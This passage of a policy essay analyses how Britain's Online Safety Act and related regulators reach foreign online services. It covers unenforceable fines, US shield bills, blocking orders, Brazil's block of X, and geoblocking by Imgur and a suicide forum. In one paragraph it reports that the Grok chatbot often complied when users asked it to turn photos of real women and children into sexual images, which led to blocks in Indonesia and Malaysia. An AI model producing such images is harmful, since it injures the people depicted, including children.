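Contreras had already concluded that he could not hear the case, so these remarks did not affect the result, and they bind no other judge. He also made the first one conditional on 4chan being right about the Constitution, which he did not decide. Byrne treats the remarks as a defeat for Ofcom, although Ofcom won the case. Still, they probably predict correctly what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect, because they summarise well-established law.

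### Why American courts refuse foreign fines

Contreras cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*. In 1984 Vladimir Matusevitch, who worked for an American-funded radio station, wrote to the *Daily Telegraph* to attack an article by Vladimir Telnikoff about the BBC's Russian service. Telnikoff sued for libel in England, claiming that the letter accused him of racism, and a jury awarded him £240,000. Telnikoff then tried to collect in Maryland, where Matusevitch lived.

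In 1995 a federal judge in Washington refused to enforce Telnikoff's English award against Matusevitch, holding that it was contrary to the public policy of Maryland and the United States. English law had required Matusevitch to defend the letter, whereas American law would have required Telnikoff to prove that it was false and that Matusevitch was at fault.

Matusevitch had asked for this ruling himself, without waiting for an American court to order him to pay. 4chan wanted much the same ruling. But Matusevitch could sue Telnikoff because Telnikoff was a private person with no immunity.

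Congress later wrote this protection into law for libel cases, after a London judge ordered Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author, to pay damages to a Saudi businessman over a book that had sold only 23 copies in England. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts must refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost in America. The Act covers only defamation, so it would not help 4chan.

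4chan would probably not need a free-speech defense, because American courts also refuse to enforce foreign penalties, whether or not they concern speech. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished between punishing a wrong against the public and compensating a private person. Ofcom's fines go to the British government and compensate nobody, so they count as penalties. The appeal judges in Yahoo's dispute with the French associations relied on the same rule.

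For a company that has moved to America, this rule is more useful than the First Amendment. If the hosting provider lost its British users' passwords and the Information Commissioner fined it for poor security, it could hardly claim that the fine restricted its speech. An American court would still be unlikely to collect the money. (Clearview AI can rely on the same rule against its European fines.)

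British courts follow a similar rule. If California fined a developer in London $1 million under its AI law, an English court would probably refuse to enforce the fine. The British government therefore has little basis for complaining that American judges are treating Ofcom unusually badly.

Britain could try to avoid the rule by relying more on private lawsuits. Byrne cites a report in the *Observer* that Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed letting people sue platforms under future British online safety laws. If a British court awarded £50,000 to a teenager harmed by a forum, the award would be compensation, not a penalty. An American court would then have to consider whether enforcing it would violate the First Amendment. The forum might well win, but it would have a harder case to make than 4chan does now.

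### How much Ofcom has collected

Ofcom's record of collecting fines is poor so far. In March 2026, in a written answer headed *Online Safety Act 2023*, a British minister reported eight fines on five providers, totalling £2 million. One had been paid, one was under appeal, and the deadline for the others had not passed. By early October, Ofcom had fined eleven providers, and only two had paid. Their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total fined.

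Most of these providers are abroad. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom imposed £6.1 million in fines on nine companies that were based outside Britain or did not disclose their location, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). In that reply, dated 18 August, Ofcom refused to say how much of the money it had received, even as a total or a range, because the law protects information about particular businesses. Seven weeks later it gave the House of Lords a total for all providers.

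On 20 October 2026, a committee of MPs questioned Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, about the fines. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes an account of the hearing by the political blog Guido Fawkes, which says Dawes admitted that firms had paid two of eleven fines, that four sites had blocked British users, and that three were still running unchanged. Eleven is actually the number of companies, as Griffiths's letter makes clear, and there were 31 fines.

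Dawes also told the MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, "there will be a point at which we have to accept" that Ofcom could not recover the money. This concession was only about collecting money, and Ofcom can still use its other powers in Britain, but Byrne took it as an admission of defeat.

Payment is also an incomplete measure of whether fines work. The four sites that blocked British users have paid no fine, but British children can no longer reach them easily. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced fines of £730,000 on a pornography provider that had by then introduced age checks. Even if Ofcom never collects the money, it has the checks it wanted. The fines have failed more clearly with the three sites that have neither paid nor made any changes.

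The record also contains little evidence about large companies. Griffiths explains that much of Ofcom's early enforcement concerned small, risky services, the vast majority of them overseas. These are the companies least likely to own anything in Britain.

Byrne argues that Ofcom's threats work even when its fines do not. By Byrne's count, Ofcom sent at least 197 notices to the United States between February 2025 and April 2026, and only four recipients, all Byrne's clients, publicly refused to comply. Byrne infers that recipients apparently obeyed the other 193 notices. But a company can ignore a notice without announcing it, and one company can receive several, so the number of companies that complied is probably lower. Still, a small company might well comply to avoid legal fees.

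### Companies with business in Britain and the EU

Meta, X and TikTok cannot simply refuse to pay a British fine as 4chan does, because they have offices and staff in London and earn money from British advertisers. They fight Ofcom in British courts instead. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against 50 from the three companies, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He also said Meta was engaging with Ofcom "despite suing us three times".

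X is American too, and its owner, Elon Musk, has often attacked European speech laws. Yet in October, Ofcom (2026) reported that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. 4chan would not even provide its risk assessment. The companies differ more in how much they have to lose in Britain than in their opinions.

The EU has similar leverage over X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the first fine under that law. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users about whether accounts were verified, that its public ad database was inadequate, and that X had not given researchers proper access to data. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

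X's European headquarters is in Dublin, and national courts can enforce the Commission's fines against companies under the EU treaties. To prevent the Commission from collecting, X would have to give up its European offices and move any revenue out of the EU as it came in. Because X sells advertising all over Europe, this would probably cost it more than the €120 million fine.

### Shield laws in Congress and the states

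American politicians have proposed shield laws, which stop a country's courts from enforcing certain foreign orders or let the targets of those orders sue whoever issued them. On 27 August 2026, Michael Rulli, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced the Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion Act, or GRANITE Act. It has a companion bill in the Senate.

The bill would bar state and federal courts in the United States from enforcing a foreign fine, order or judgment based on a "foreign censorship law". R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* explains that the term covers laws that restrict or penalise expression, target speech because of its content, viewpoint or speaker, or require disclosures likely to discourage speech. A law counts only if recognising it in an American court would also conflict with the First Amendment.

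The bill would also let an American who receives such an order sue the foreign regulator, and would remove the regulator's immunity in these cases. If the claimant won, the court would declare the order unenforceable in the United States but would not award damages.

If the bill had been law in 2025, Contreras could not have dismissed 4chan's case on immunity grounds. He would have had to decide whether Ofcom's demands conflicted with the First Amendment, and 4chan might have won a declaration that American courts would not enforce them. Ofcom could still have fined 4chan and seized anything it owned in Britain.

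In *The GRANITE Act*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) argues that the bill would protect Americans of every political viewpoint and give them targeted relief. The case for the bill is that a threat can silence people even if nobody can carry it out. A forum owner in Ohio who receives an email about an £18 million fine may not know that American courts would refuse to collect it, and may delete lawful posts or close the site.

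The ban on enforcement would mostly confirm what judges already do, as Byrne acknowledges. The right to sue would change more, but it would be of limited use to a small forum that had to pay its lawyers, unlike 4chan, whose lawyers worked for free. It also risks being copied by other countries. If Britain removed immunity in the same way, a British company could sue the US Federal Trade Commission in London over a demand the agency sent it.

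The HOMEFRONT Act, a second Republican bill introduced in the House in September 2026, has similar aims. Tsai quotes Byrne as writing that it would also let Americans sue foreign regulators. XBIZ's *Second Bill Proposed to Shield US Sites From 'Foreign Censorship'* (2026) reports that the bill would bar American courts from helping to enforce foreign speech restrictions that the First Amendment would forbid at home, potentially including age verification laws. Neither GRANITE nor HOMEFRONT had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their supporters would then need votes from the new Democratic majorities to pass them.

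Several states have considered their own shield laws. Wyoming's House of Representatives passed one by 46 to 12 in February 2026, but it stalled in the state Senate. Under the bill, a regulator that threatened an American with a fine could owe damages of at least $1 million or the maximum fine it had threatened, whichever was higher. Byrne calculated that four emails, each threatening a fine of £18 million, could have cost Ofcom £72 million, its entire annual online safety budget.

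A Wyoming court would have struggled to award that money, because federal law controls foreign governments' immunity from lawsuits. Wyoming's legislators plan to try again in 2027 with a bill that only blocks enforcement. In July 2026, the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws for states, adopted a similar text. A bill in West Virginia did not advance, and supporters in New Hampshire planned to introduce one based on the council's model.

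These laws would be most useful to companies that keep everything in the United States. Byrne accepts that a company with employees, data centres or bank accounts abroad would have to consider giving them up to benefit fully from the federal bill. To do that, the hosting provider that left London would have to move the £300,000 out of Britain, and X would have to leave Dublin.

### Visas and the Federal Trade Commission

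The US government has also pressured foreign officials directly. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. In July the government revoked de Moraes's visa and froze any assets he had in the United States. In December it lifted the financial sanctions on him and barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act.

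In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that a company might break American law if it censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. He named the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act as laws that might lead companies to do this.

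A company can usually obey both sides by treating users differently by location. If the hosting provider checked the ages of only its British users, Ferguson would have little to object to. If it applied the British checks to everyone because one system was cheaper, its American users might complain that it had broken its privacy promises. The FTC's warning therefore makes it riskier to apply European rules worldwide, but a company can still follow them in Europe.

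### The European reply

British and EU officials answer that their laws protect people at home. RPC notes that a global platform may need separate controls for British users if its usual ones don't meet Ofcom's standards. On this view, Ofcom can demand age checks to protect children in Manchester without censoring Americans, because a reader in Chicago can still see everything on 4chan. The European Commission likewise says the EU has a sovereign right to set rules for companies that do business in its market, wherever they come from.

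This is a good answer for the £450,000 fine over age checks. It is less convincing for the information requests, because 4chan's staff would have to write the risk assessment in America, under threat of a penalty, even though its purpose is to protect people in Britain. Even so, the requests do not stop any American from speaking. They are more like American agencies' demands for records from foreign banks with American customers.

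The United States also punishes foreigners for serving its residents from abroad, as it did with the online poker company PokerStars, so it can't easily object to all regulation of foreign websites. Its objection to Ofcom is easier to defend if it is limited to speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than British law does.

The two sides disagree less about what Britain may do on its own territory. Byrne expects that Ofcom may try to have 4chan blocked in Britain and accepts that Britain has the sovereign right to do this, though 4chan refuses to help.

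## Cutting off a foreign service through local companies

Ofcom cannot make 4chan obey it, but it can act through the companies that connect British people to the site. A blocking order requires companies such as BT and Vodafone to cut off a service. These companies have offices, equipment and bank accounts in Britain, so a British court can punish them if they ignore the order, and no foreign court needs to help. Goldsmith had this kind of measure in mind in 1998 when he argued that a state could act within its own borders against an operator it could not reach.

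### What local companies can do

Governments have tried to use almost every kind of company that connects a foreign service to its users or its money, but none of these companies can cut the service off completely.

| Local company | What an order makes it do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access provider | Refuse to connect customers to the site | Access through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes users appear to be elsewhere |
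| App store | Stop offering the app in the country | Using copies already on phones, or the website |
| Search engine | Remove the site from its results | Visiting the site by anyone who knows its address |
| Payment firm | Stop passing money to the service | Using the service for free |
| Advertising network | Stop placing advertisements on the service | Selling advertising space directly |
| Local host | Switch off the servers | Returning from a host abroad |

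Orders to payment firms and advertisers leave a foreign site accessible but make it less profitable. In 2006, the US Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and told banks and card companies to block them. PartyGaming, a poker company in Gibraltar that earned most of its revenue from Americans, stopped taking their bets, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars stayed in the American market, and prosecutors brought their case against it five years later. Such a law would have much less effect on a site that volunteers run for free.

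Ordering a local host to cut off a foreign service is the most drastic measure, but it no longer threatens the hosting provider that left London, because that provider took its servers with it.

### Restriction orders under the Online Safety Act

The British law has separate orders for weakening a service and for blocking it. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 144* (2023), Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against companies that help a site operate or that display its content. The Act's examples are payment firms, search engines, social networks that show the site's material, and companies that place advertisements. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, expected in *Access denied*, its analysis of the bill, that the orders would also cover hosts such as Amazon Web Services. The final wording is broad enough to include them, since it covers any service that helps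 the site, even indirectly.

Only Ofcom can apply. In the usual case, the court must find that:

- the site's provider has broken a duty that Ofcom can enforce, and is still breaking it
- the provider has ignored Ofcom's decision or would probably do so, has not paid a fine for the breach, or poses a risk too serious to wait for the normal procedure
- the company that would receive the order does provide a service to the site
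- the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK, and proportionate to the risk

Ofcom can apply because of an unpaid fine only if its decision did not also tell the provider to take other steps. It can also apply if a provider keeps ignoring a notice about terrorist material or child sexual abuse.

An access restriction order goes further and can make internet access providers block a site and app stores remove its app. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 146* (2023) allows one only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm, or probably would fail. Ofcom can therefore skip the milder order if it can show that the order would probably fail. For example, cutting off advertising would do little about a forum that has no advertisements.

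Both kinds of order must end on a set date or after a fixed period, and must affect only British users as far as possible. The court must weigh the rights of the site, those users and the companies that would have to act. It can require a company to end a contract with the site and, where appropriate, make an order without warning anyone.

The orders can also cover companies outside the UK, but this brings back the problem they were meant to solve. A British court cannot compel a small American advertising network that has no business in Britain, just as it cannot compel 4chan.

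Interim versions of both orders have existed since January 2024. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 145* (2023) lets a court restrict a service before Ofcom has established a breach. The court must find that a breach is likely, that the harm is too serious for it to wait, and that an application for a full order would have a reasonable basis. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 147* (2023) applies a similar test to interim blocking by access providers and app stores.

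### Why Ofcom has not obtained an order

Ofcom did not appear to have obtained any of these orders by November 2026. A British minister called them "sanctions of last resort" in a written answer in April, *Internet* (Narayan, 2026).

Ofcom came closest to seeking a block in the case of an American forum about suicide, which campaigners have linked with more than 130 deaths in Britain. In 2025 the forum became the first service Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and began preparing to ask a court for a block. The forum then closed a gap in its own blocking of British visitors. In *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), published in July, Ofcom explained that it could no longer apply for the block because the provider had stopped breaking the Act. The fine was still unpaid, but Ofcom could not apply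 on that basis alone.

Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order, which would have taken effect automatically if the forum let British visitors back in, but found that the Act did not allow one. Major search engines removed links to the forum without an order. Ofcom also told internet providers that its rules on treating internet traffic equally did not stop them from blocking suicide material with the content filters they offer customers.

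In October, Griffiths suggested several changes to a House of Lords committee:

- Courts could make orders in advance against sites that have stopped breaking the Act but could easily start again.
- An unpaid fine could be enough for an order by itself.
- For an urgent interim order, Ofcom would need only grounds to suspect a breach and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. At present, proving a likely breach takes nearly as much evidence as a full order.
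- The Act would say expressly that an order can extend to copies of a blocked site without another hearing.
- In urgent cases, Ofcom could itself require a provider to act while an investigation continued.

Interim orders already exist and would still need a judge, so Byrne's description of the wider interim powers as more or less unilateral censorship is too strong for them. Only the last suggestion would bypass the court. It would apply to the site itself, and a company like 4chan would presumably ignore it.

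An order made in advance seems reasonable for a site that has repeatedly endangered people, since it wouldn't affect the site as long as the site stayed closed to British visitors. Blocking a site just for an unpaid fine is harder to justify. If a pornography company has introduced proper age checks, blocking its site no longer protects any children and only punishes adult users for the company's debt. Griffiths responds that the threat of blocking would deter other companies from refusing to pay.

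Koopman (2026), in *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*, reported in September that the minister Lisa Nandy had signalled further regulation. But Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped to create the Online Safety Act, thinks the regulator, Ofcom, is too cautious with the powers it already has. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026) that the law "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take".

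The suicide forum case supports both views. By July 2026 the Act did prevent Ofcom from applying for an order, but Ofcom had been investigating a dangerous site for more than a year before that and could have tried for an interim order. Other sites are still candidates for an order. According to the account that Tsai quotes, three fined sites were running unchanged, and unlike the forum, they may still be breaking the Act.

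### Brazil and X

Other governments have been much quicker to block. On 17 August 2024, X closed its Brazilian office in a dispute with Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who later pursued Rumble. He had ordered X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy, and X said he had threatened to arrest its representative. De Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative. It did not, and on 30 August he ordered access providers to block X throughout Brazil. A panel of five justices, including de Moraes, unanimously upheld the order three days later.

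De Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to get around the block. To cover X's fines, he froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider that Elon Musk also controls. Starlink at first refused to block X, then complied.

X eventually suspended the accounts, named a representative and paid fines of about 28.6 million reais, or roughly $5 million. De Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days. He had used it to collect a debt, which Ofcom now wants to be able to do too.

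Brazil's pressure on X worked partly because X had about 20 million users there and Musk had another business in the country. In February 2025, de Moraes had Rumble blocked for similar reasons. Rumble had far less to lose in Brazil, and it was still refusing to comply months later.

The order against Starlink also shows a risk of this method. Starlink and X have the same controlling owner but are separate companies with different shareholders. If a court can make any company pay a website's fines because the same person controls both, foreign investors may hesitate to keep money in the country.

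### DeepSeek and Grok

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released a chatbot in January 2025 that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

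DeepSeek's defence was weak, because its app had been available in Apple's and Google's Italian app stores until the day before the order. The order was addressed to DeepSeek, not to internet access providers, so people who already had the app could keep using it at first, and the website still opened. A year later, DeepSeek was cooperating with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed an investigation after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could make mistakes.

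In June 2025, the Berlin data protection authority reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Act required both companies to review the report but let them decide whether to block the app.

Indonesia and Malaysia went further and blocked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, on 10 and 11 January 2026 respectively. Users had been asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images, and it had often done so. Malaysia acted after its regulator had sent notices to X and found the replies inadequate. Neither country blocked X, where people could also use Grok.

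X restricted the image tool within days. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. The blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but British, European and Californian authorities were investigating Grok at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much the blocks achieved by themselves.

### The American law on TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would cut off TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. Congress feared that China's government could obtain data about Americans or influence what they saw. The law barred app stores from distributing or updating the app in the United States, and barred hosting companies from supporting its distribution there. It did not forbid anyone to use TikTok or require internet access providers to block it.

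The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, so an app store could in theory have owed $850 billion for 170 million American users. This gave Apple and Google a strong reason to comply.

TikTok challenged the law under the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but found that keeping Americans' data from China was a good enough reason for it, and one unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok.

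TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January, a few hours before the law took effect, and returned the next day after Donald Trump promised not to enforce it. He took office on 20 January and ordered the first of several delays in enforcement. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after they had received assurances from the Justice Department. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

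A law aimed at intermediaries therefore stopped one of the country's most popular apps overnight, without any enforcement against ByteDance in Beijing. It also gave the president great power over the app stores, because they were breaking the law during the delays and depended on his promise not to punish them.

### Arresting the people who run a service

A company can keep its money out of a country, but the people who run it may still want to travel there. In July 2006, American police arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of the betting company BetOnSports, while he was changing planes in Texas on his way from London to Costa Rica. He later received a 33-month prison sentence.

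Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, runs the messaging service from Dubai and is also a French citizen. French police arrested him at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation for alleged complicity in crimes committed through Telegram, including drug dealing and the distribution of child abuse images, and for refusing to give information to the authorities. He had to post bail of €5 million and stay in France.

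The judges let Durov travel to Dubai in March 2025 and lifted his remaining travel restrictions that November, while the investigation continued. He denies wrongdoing and argues that prosecutors should not hold a chief executive responsible for what users do.

In September 2024, soon after the arrest, Telegram widened the range of crimes for which it would give users' phone numbers and IP addresses to the authorities. According to its own figures, it answered 10 French requests for data in the first half of 2024 and 883 in the second. Durov says Telegram had always answered valid requests, and that the French police had only just begun to send them through the proper channel. This may explain part of the increase, but such a large change so soon after the arrest is unlikely to be a coincidence.

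Arrest can work where fines fail, because nobody can treat a prison sentence as a business expense. It is also much harsher, and prosecutors can use it against a person whose company has broken no law at home. Ofcom can rarely threaten arrest, because few breaches of the Online Safety Act are crimes. Prosecutors also cannot bring a case once Ofcom has imposed a fine or a court has granted a restriction order, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act*.

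### How much blocking reduces use

Since 2011, British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. *Major UK ISPs ordered to block five pirate streaming sites* (Tyson, 2021) describes an order that Hollywood studios and Netflix obtained together. These orders have produced some of the best evidence on what blocking achieves.

The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues measured the effects of blocking pirate sites in Britain by comparing internet users who had visited the blocked sites with others who had not. After courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites and did not use legal services more. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell, and the affected users' visits to paid legal services rose by 7 to 12%. Blocking dozens of sites at once made piracy inconvenient enough that some people gave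 it up.

Britain's age checks for pornography, which began on 25 July 2025, put an obstacle in front of users similar to a block. By Ofcom's count, daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Visits to pornographic sites from Britain fell by about a third.

That overstates the decline, because a British visitor who uses a VPN may count as Dutch or American. But people also use VPNs for work and privacy, and the lasting increase of 250,000 daily users is small compared with the millions of British adults who visit such sites. Most people apparently accepted the checks, went to sites without them or visited less.

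An experiment in China suggests that many people do not bother to get around a block even when it is easy. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them to. But a student with little interest in foreign news is easier to discourage than a regular user of 4chan.

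A block is expensive for a company that depends on advertising or subscriptions, even if some users get around it. The hosting provider that left London can ignore Ofcom's fines, but it could lose £1 million a year if a block kept away only half of its British users. It would probably lose more, because British advertisers would not pay to reach users who got around the block and seemed to be in the Netherlands.

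4chan depends much less on British visitors, and Byrne says it has already accounted for the cost of a block.

### Mistakes, costs and precedents

Blocking can hit the wrong sites, especially when it is done fast. In February 2024, Italy launched Piracy Shield, mainly to stop illegal broadcasts of football matches. Rights holders report an address, and access providers must block it within 30 minutes, with no judge involved. But thousands of unrelated websites can share one IP address. Within weeks, the system had blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, making many lawful sites unreachable. In October 2024 it blocked part of Google Drive, so Italians could not open their own files. A 2025 study led by researchers at the University of Twente found that Piracy Shield's blocks had affected more than 500 lawful websites.

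The British orders have better safeguards, since a judge normally hears the evidence first and must limit the effect on other services. The faster orders Ofcom wants would weaken this protection a little. Even an accurate block can remove too much, because access providers usually cannot see which page of an encrypted site someone is reading. To block one illegal discussion on 4chan, a court would probably have to block the whole site, including boards on unrelated subjects such as cookery and origami.

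Blocking also imposes costs on companies that have done nothing wrong. In a 2018 case about sites selling counterfeit watches and jewellery, the UK Supreme Court held that the brands had to pay the access providers' costs of carrying out the blocks, because the providers were innocent and the brands benefited. In Italy, by contrast, the communications regulator announced a fine of more than €14 million on Cloudflare in January 2026 for refusing to carry out Piracy Shield's blocks, and the company threatened to remove its servers from Italian cities. A state that puts too much pressure on intermediaries may drive them abroad too.

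The most serious objection is that a system built to block dangerous sites can later block political ones. Russia's internet blacklist began in 2012 with child abuse images, drugs and suicide, much the same subjects that worry British regulators. By March 2014, prosecutors could have sites blocked without a court order, and they used this power against several opposition news sites. When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, it also cut off millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Telegram kept working for most users, and Russia lifted the block two years later.

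Russia's history is a good reason to insist on independent judges, published orders and end dates, and to be wary of letting a regulator act alone. Russia would no doubt have found a way to silence its opposition without a British example.

One advantage of blocking is that it respects other countries more than fining their companies does. Ofcom's demand for a risk assessment required 4chan's staff in America to do work, but if a British court ordered BT to block the site, nobody in America would have to do anything. As Byrne puts it, Britain would be "censoring its own people and ISPs, rather than censoring my client".

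The main drawback of blocking a site is that people in Britain lose access to whatever was lawful and useful on it. But British voters can remove a government that blocks too much, a remedy that an American forum owner doesn't have. A narrow court-ordered block is therefore easier to defend than a series of fines that nobody can collect when a site seriously endangers people and its owner refuses to cooperate.

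## Leaving a market and orders that apply worldwide

A company can turn away a country's users itself, without waiting for a court to cut off their access. It does this by geoblocking, which means refusing visitors who appear to be in that country.

Giving up a country's users is also how a company can escape most laws that reach foreign services. The hosting provider that left London kept its British users, so the Online Safety Act still applied to it. If it had stayed in London but blocked every British visitor, it would probably have escaped the Act, because none of the three conditions for having links with the UK depends on having an office there.

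Some laws can still apply to a company that has left a market. Because of the London office, the UK GDPR would still have covered much of the company's data, wherever its users were. The EU's AI Act can apply to a developer that sells nothing in the EU if a customer uses its system's output there. But a forum or social network with no office or users in a country normally has no duties there.

### How geoblocking works

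To block visitors from Britain, a website can look up each visitor's IP address in a database that matches addresses to countries, and show an error page if the database places the address in Britain. The database suppliers work from the records of the organisations that hand out addresses and from measurements of how data travels. A company with an app can also withdraw it from the British app stores.

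The experts in the Yahoo case estimated in 2000 that a site could recognise about 70% of French users by their IP addresses. Suppliers of location databases now commonly claim to identify the right country for more than 99% of addresses. Blocks are less effective than that figure suggests, because some people use an address from another country. If someone in Leeds connects through a VPN server in Amsterdam, the database correctly lists the address as Dutch and the site lets the person in. Phone companies also often route a traveller's data through the home country, so an American tourist in London may get past a British block, and a Londoner on holiday in Spain may still be blocked.

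Even a block that fails for only a small share of users lets many people into a large site. If 1% of the hosting provider's million British users got past its block, it would still have 10,000 British users.

### When Ofcom accepts a block

Ofcom lets services block British visitors instead of protecting them. Its *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) calls this "their choice" but says services must maintain the block consistently and must not encourage people to get around it, for example by linking to a VPN.

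Several services have ended their dealings with Ofcom by blocking British users. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Krakenfiles* reports that the regulator learned in July 2025 that Krakenfiles had restricted British IP addresses, and closed its case that October. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reports that another seven sites blocked British users after Ofcom staff contacted them. Five hosted graphic violence and two hosted suicide content.

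Blocking a country's users does not cancel a fine for earlier conduct. First Time Videos, a pornography provider, paid its £80,000 fine and blocked British users before Ofcom closed the case, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

The law firm Linklaters agrees in *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* that blocking UK users can take a provider outside the Act. The wording leaves some doubt, because the condition about harm covers a dangerous service if people in the UK can use it, and almost anyone with a VPN can use almost any site. Ofcom does not read the condition so literally that a dangerous site could leave the UK only by closing down everywhere.

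### Imgur

Imgur, an American site for sharing images, blocked users in Britain on 30 September 2025. Its owner, MediaLab, is based in California and had no office or staff in Britain. Since December 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had been investigating how Imgur handled children's data, and on 10 September 2025 it proposed a fine of £393,000.

British visitors now saw a message that the content was not available in their region. Greenberg reported in *Imgur Blocks UK Access Following ICO Investigation* that Imgur pictures also vanished from other websites for British readers. A British knitting forum, for example, would have lost the photographs its members had stored on Imgur, although it had nothing to do with the dispute.

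The ICO warned that leaving the country would not excuse earlier breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO*. In February 2026, the ICO fined MediaLab £247,590. Its *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc. under Section 155(1) Data Protection Act 2018* (2026) covers the period from September 2021, when MediaLab bought Imgur, to the day of the block. MediaLab had let children under 13 use the site with a parent's supervision but had not checked anyone's age, obtained parents' consent or assessed the risks to children.

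Byrne wrote on the day of the block that Imgur had invoked the US Constitution and "told British regulators to take a hike". But MediaLab later answered the ICO through a law firm, accepted the provisional findings, and promised age checks and parental consent if Imgur ever returned to Britain. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026) lists this cooperation among the factors the ICO considered when setting the fine, which was 37% lower than the one it had proposed.

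The ICO treated MediaLab's breaches as ending on the day of the block. The law may still apply to data a company holds about its former British users, since storing data counts as processing it. Deleting the old accounts would be safer than keeping them.

### Kiwi Farms and the suicide forum

Kiwi Farms, a forum that joined 4chan in suing Ofcom, blocked British visitors to stay outside the Online Safety Act and later let them back in, according to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and kiwifarms plead the first the fourth and the fifth amendments* (2025). Ofcom had suspended its inquiry after the block and taken no formal action. By Katten's summary, Ofcom argued in court in Washington that Kiwi Farms had no standing to sue because Ofcom had not done anything to it. The judge dismissed the case on immunity grounds instead, but a company that blocks users in a country may weaken a court challenge to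 that country's regulator.

Ofcom's dispute with the American suicide forum lasted longer because the forum's block had gaps. The forum first blocked British IP addresses on 1 July 2025. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, it claimed First Amendment protection but said that British enforcement could lead to "criminal liability or service disruption". Ofcom's threats therefore had some effect, although the forum has never paid its fine.

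At first, the page shown to British visitors promoted ways around the block, until Ofcom got the forum to remove that material. In November, the charity Samaritans found that people in Britain could still open the forum at a second address. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) reports that the block still had one gap, since registered users in Britain could log in without a VPN. Ofcom relied on this gap in May 2026 when it decided that the Act still applied to the forum.

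After the forum closed that gap, Ofcom announced on 20 July that it could do no more. People could still reach the forum through a VPN, and a very small number of registered users could reach it without one. Ofcom had found no further change that would keep out many more people in Britain "without impacting users globally", and the Act gives it no power over the forum's use elsewhere.

The forum cannot tell a British visitor who uses a VPN from a Dutch or American one, so to keep out the British visitors it would have to refuse everyone who uses a VPN. In 2023, Meta stopped people in the EU from using VPNs to join its social network Threads, but Meta knows far more about its users than an anonymous forum does. The forum could perhaps close accounts that people opened from Britain before the block, if it kept a record of them.

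*UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that campaigners condemned Ofcom's decision. Their criticism is reasonable, because someone in a crisis may be unusually determined to reach the forum. But a British court order requiring internet access providers to block it would have had much the same weakness, since a VPN gets around that kind of block too. Its advantage would have been that the forum couldn't reverse it.

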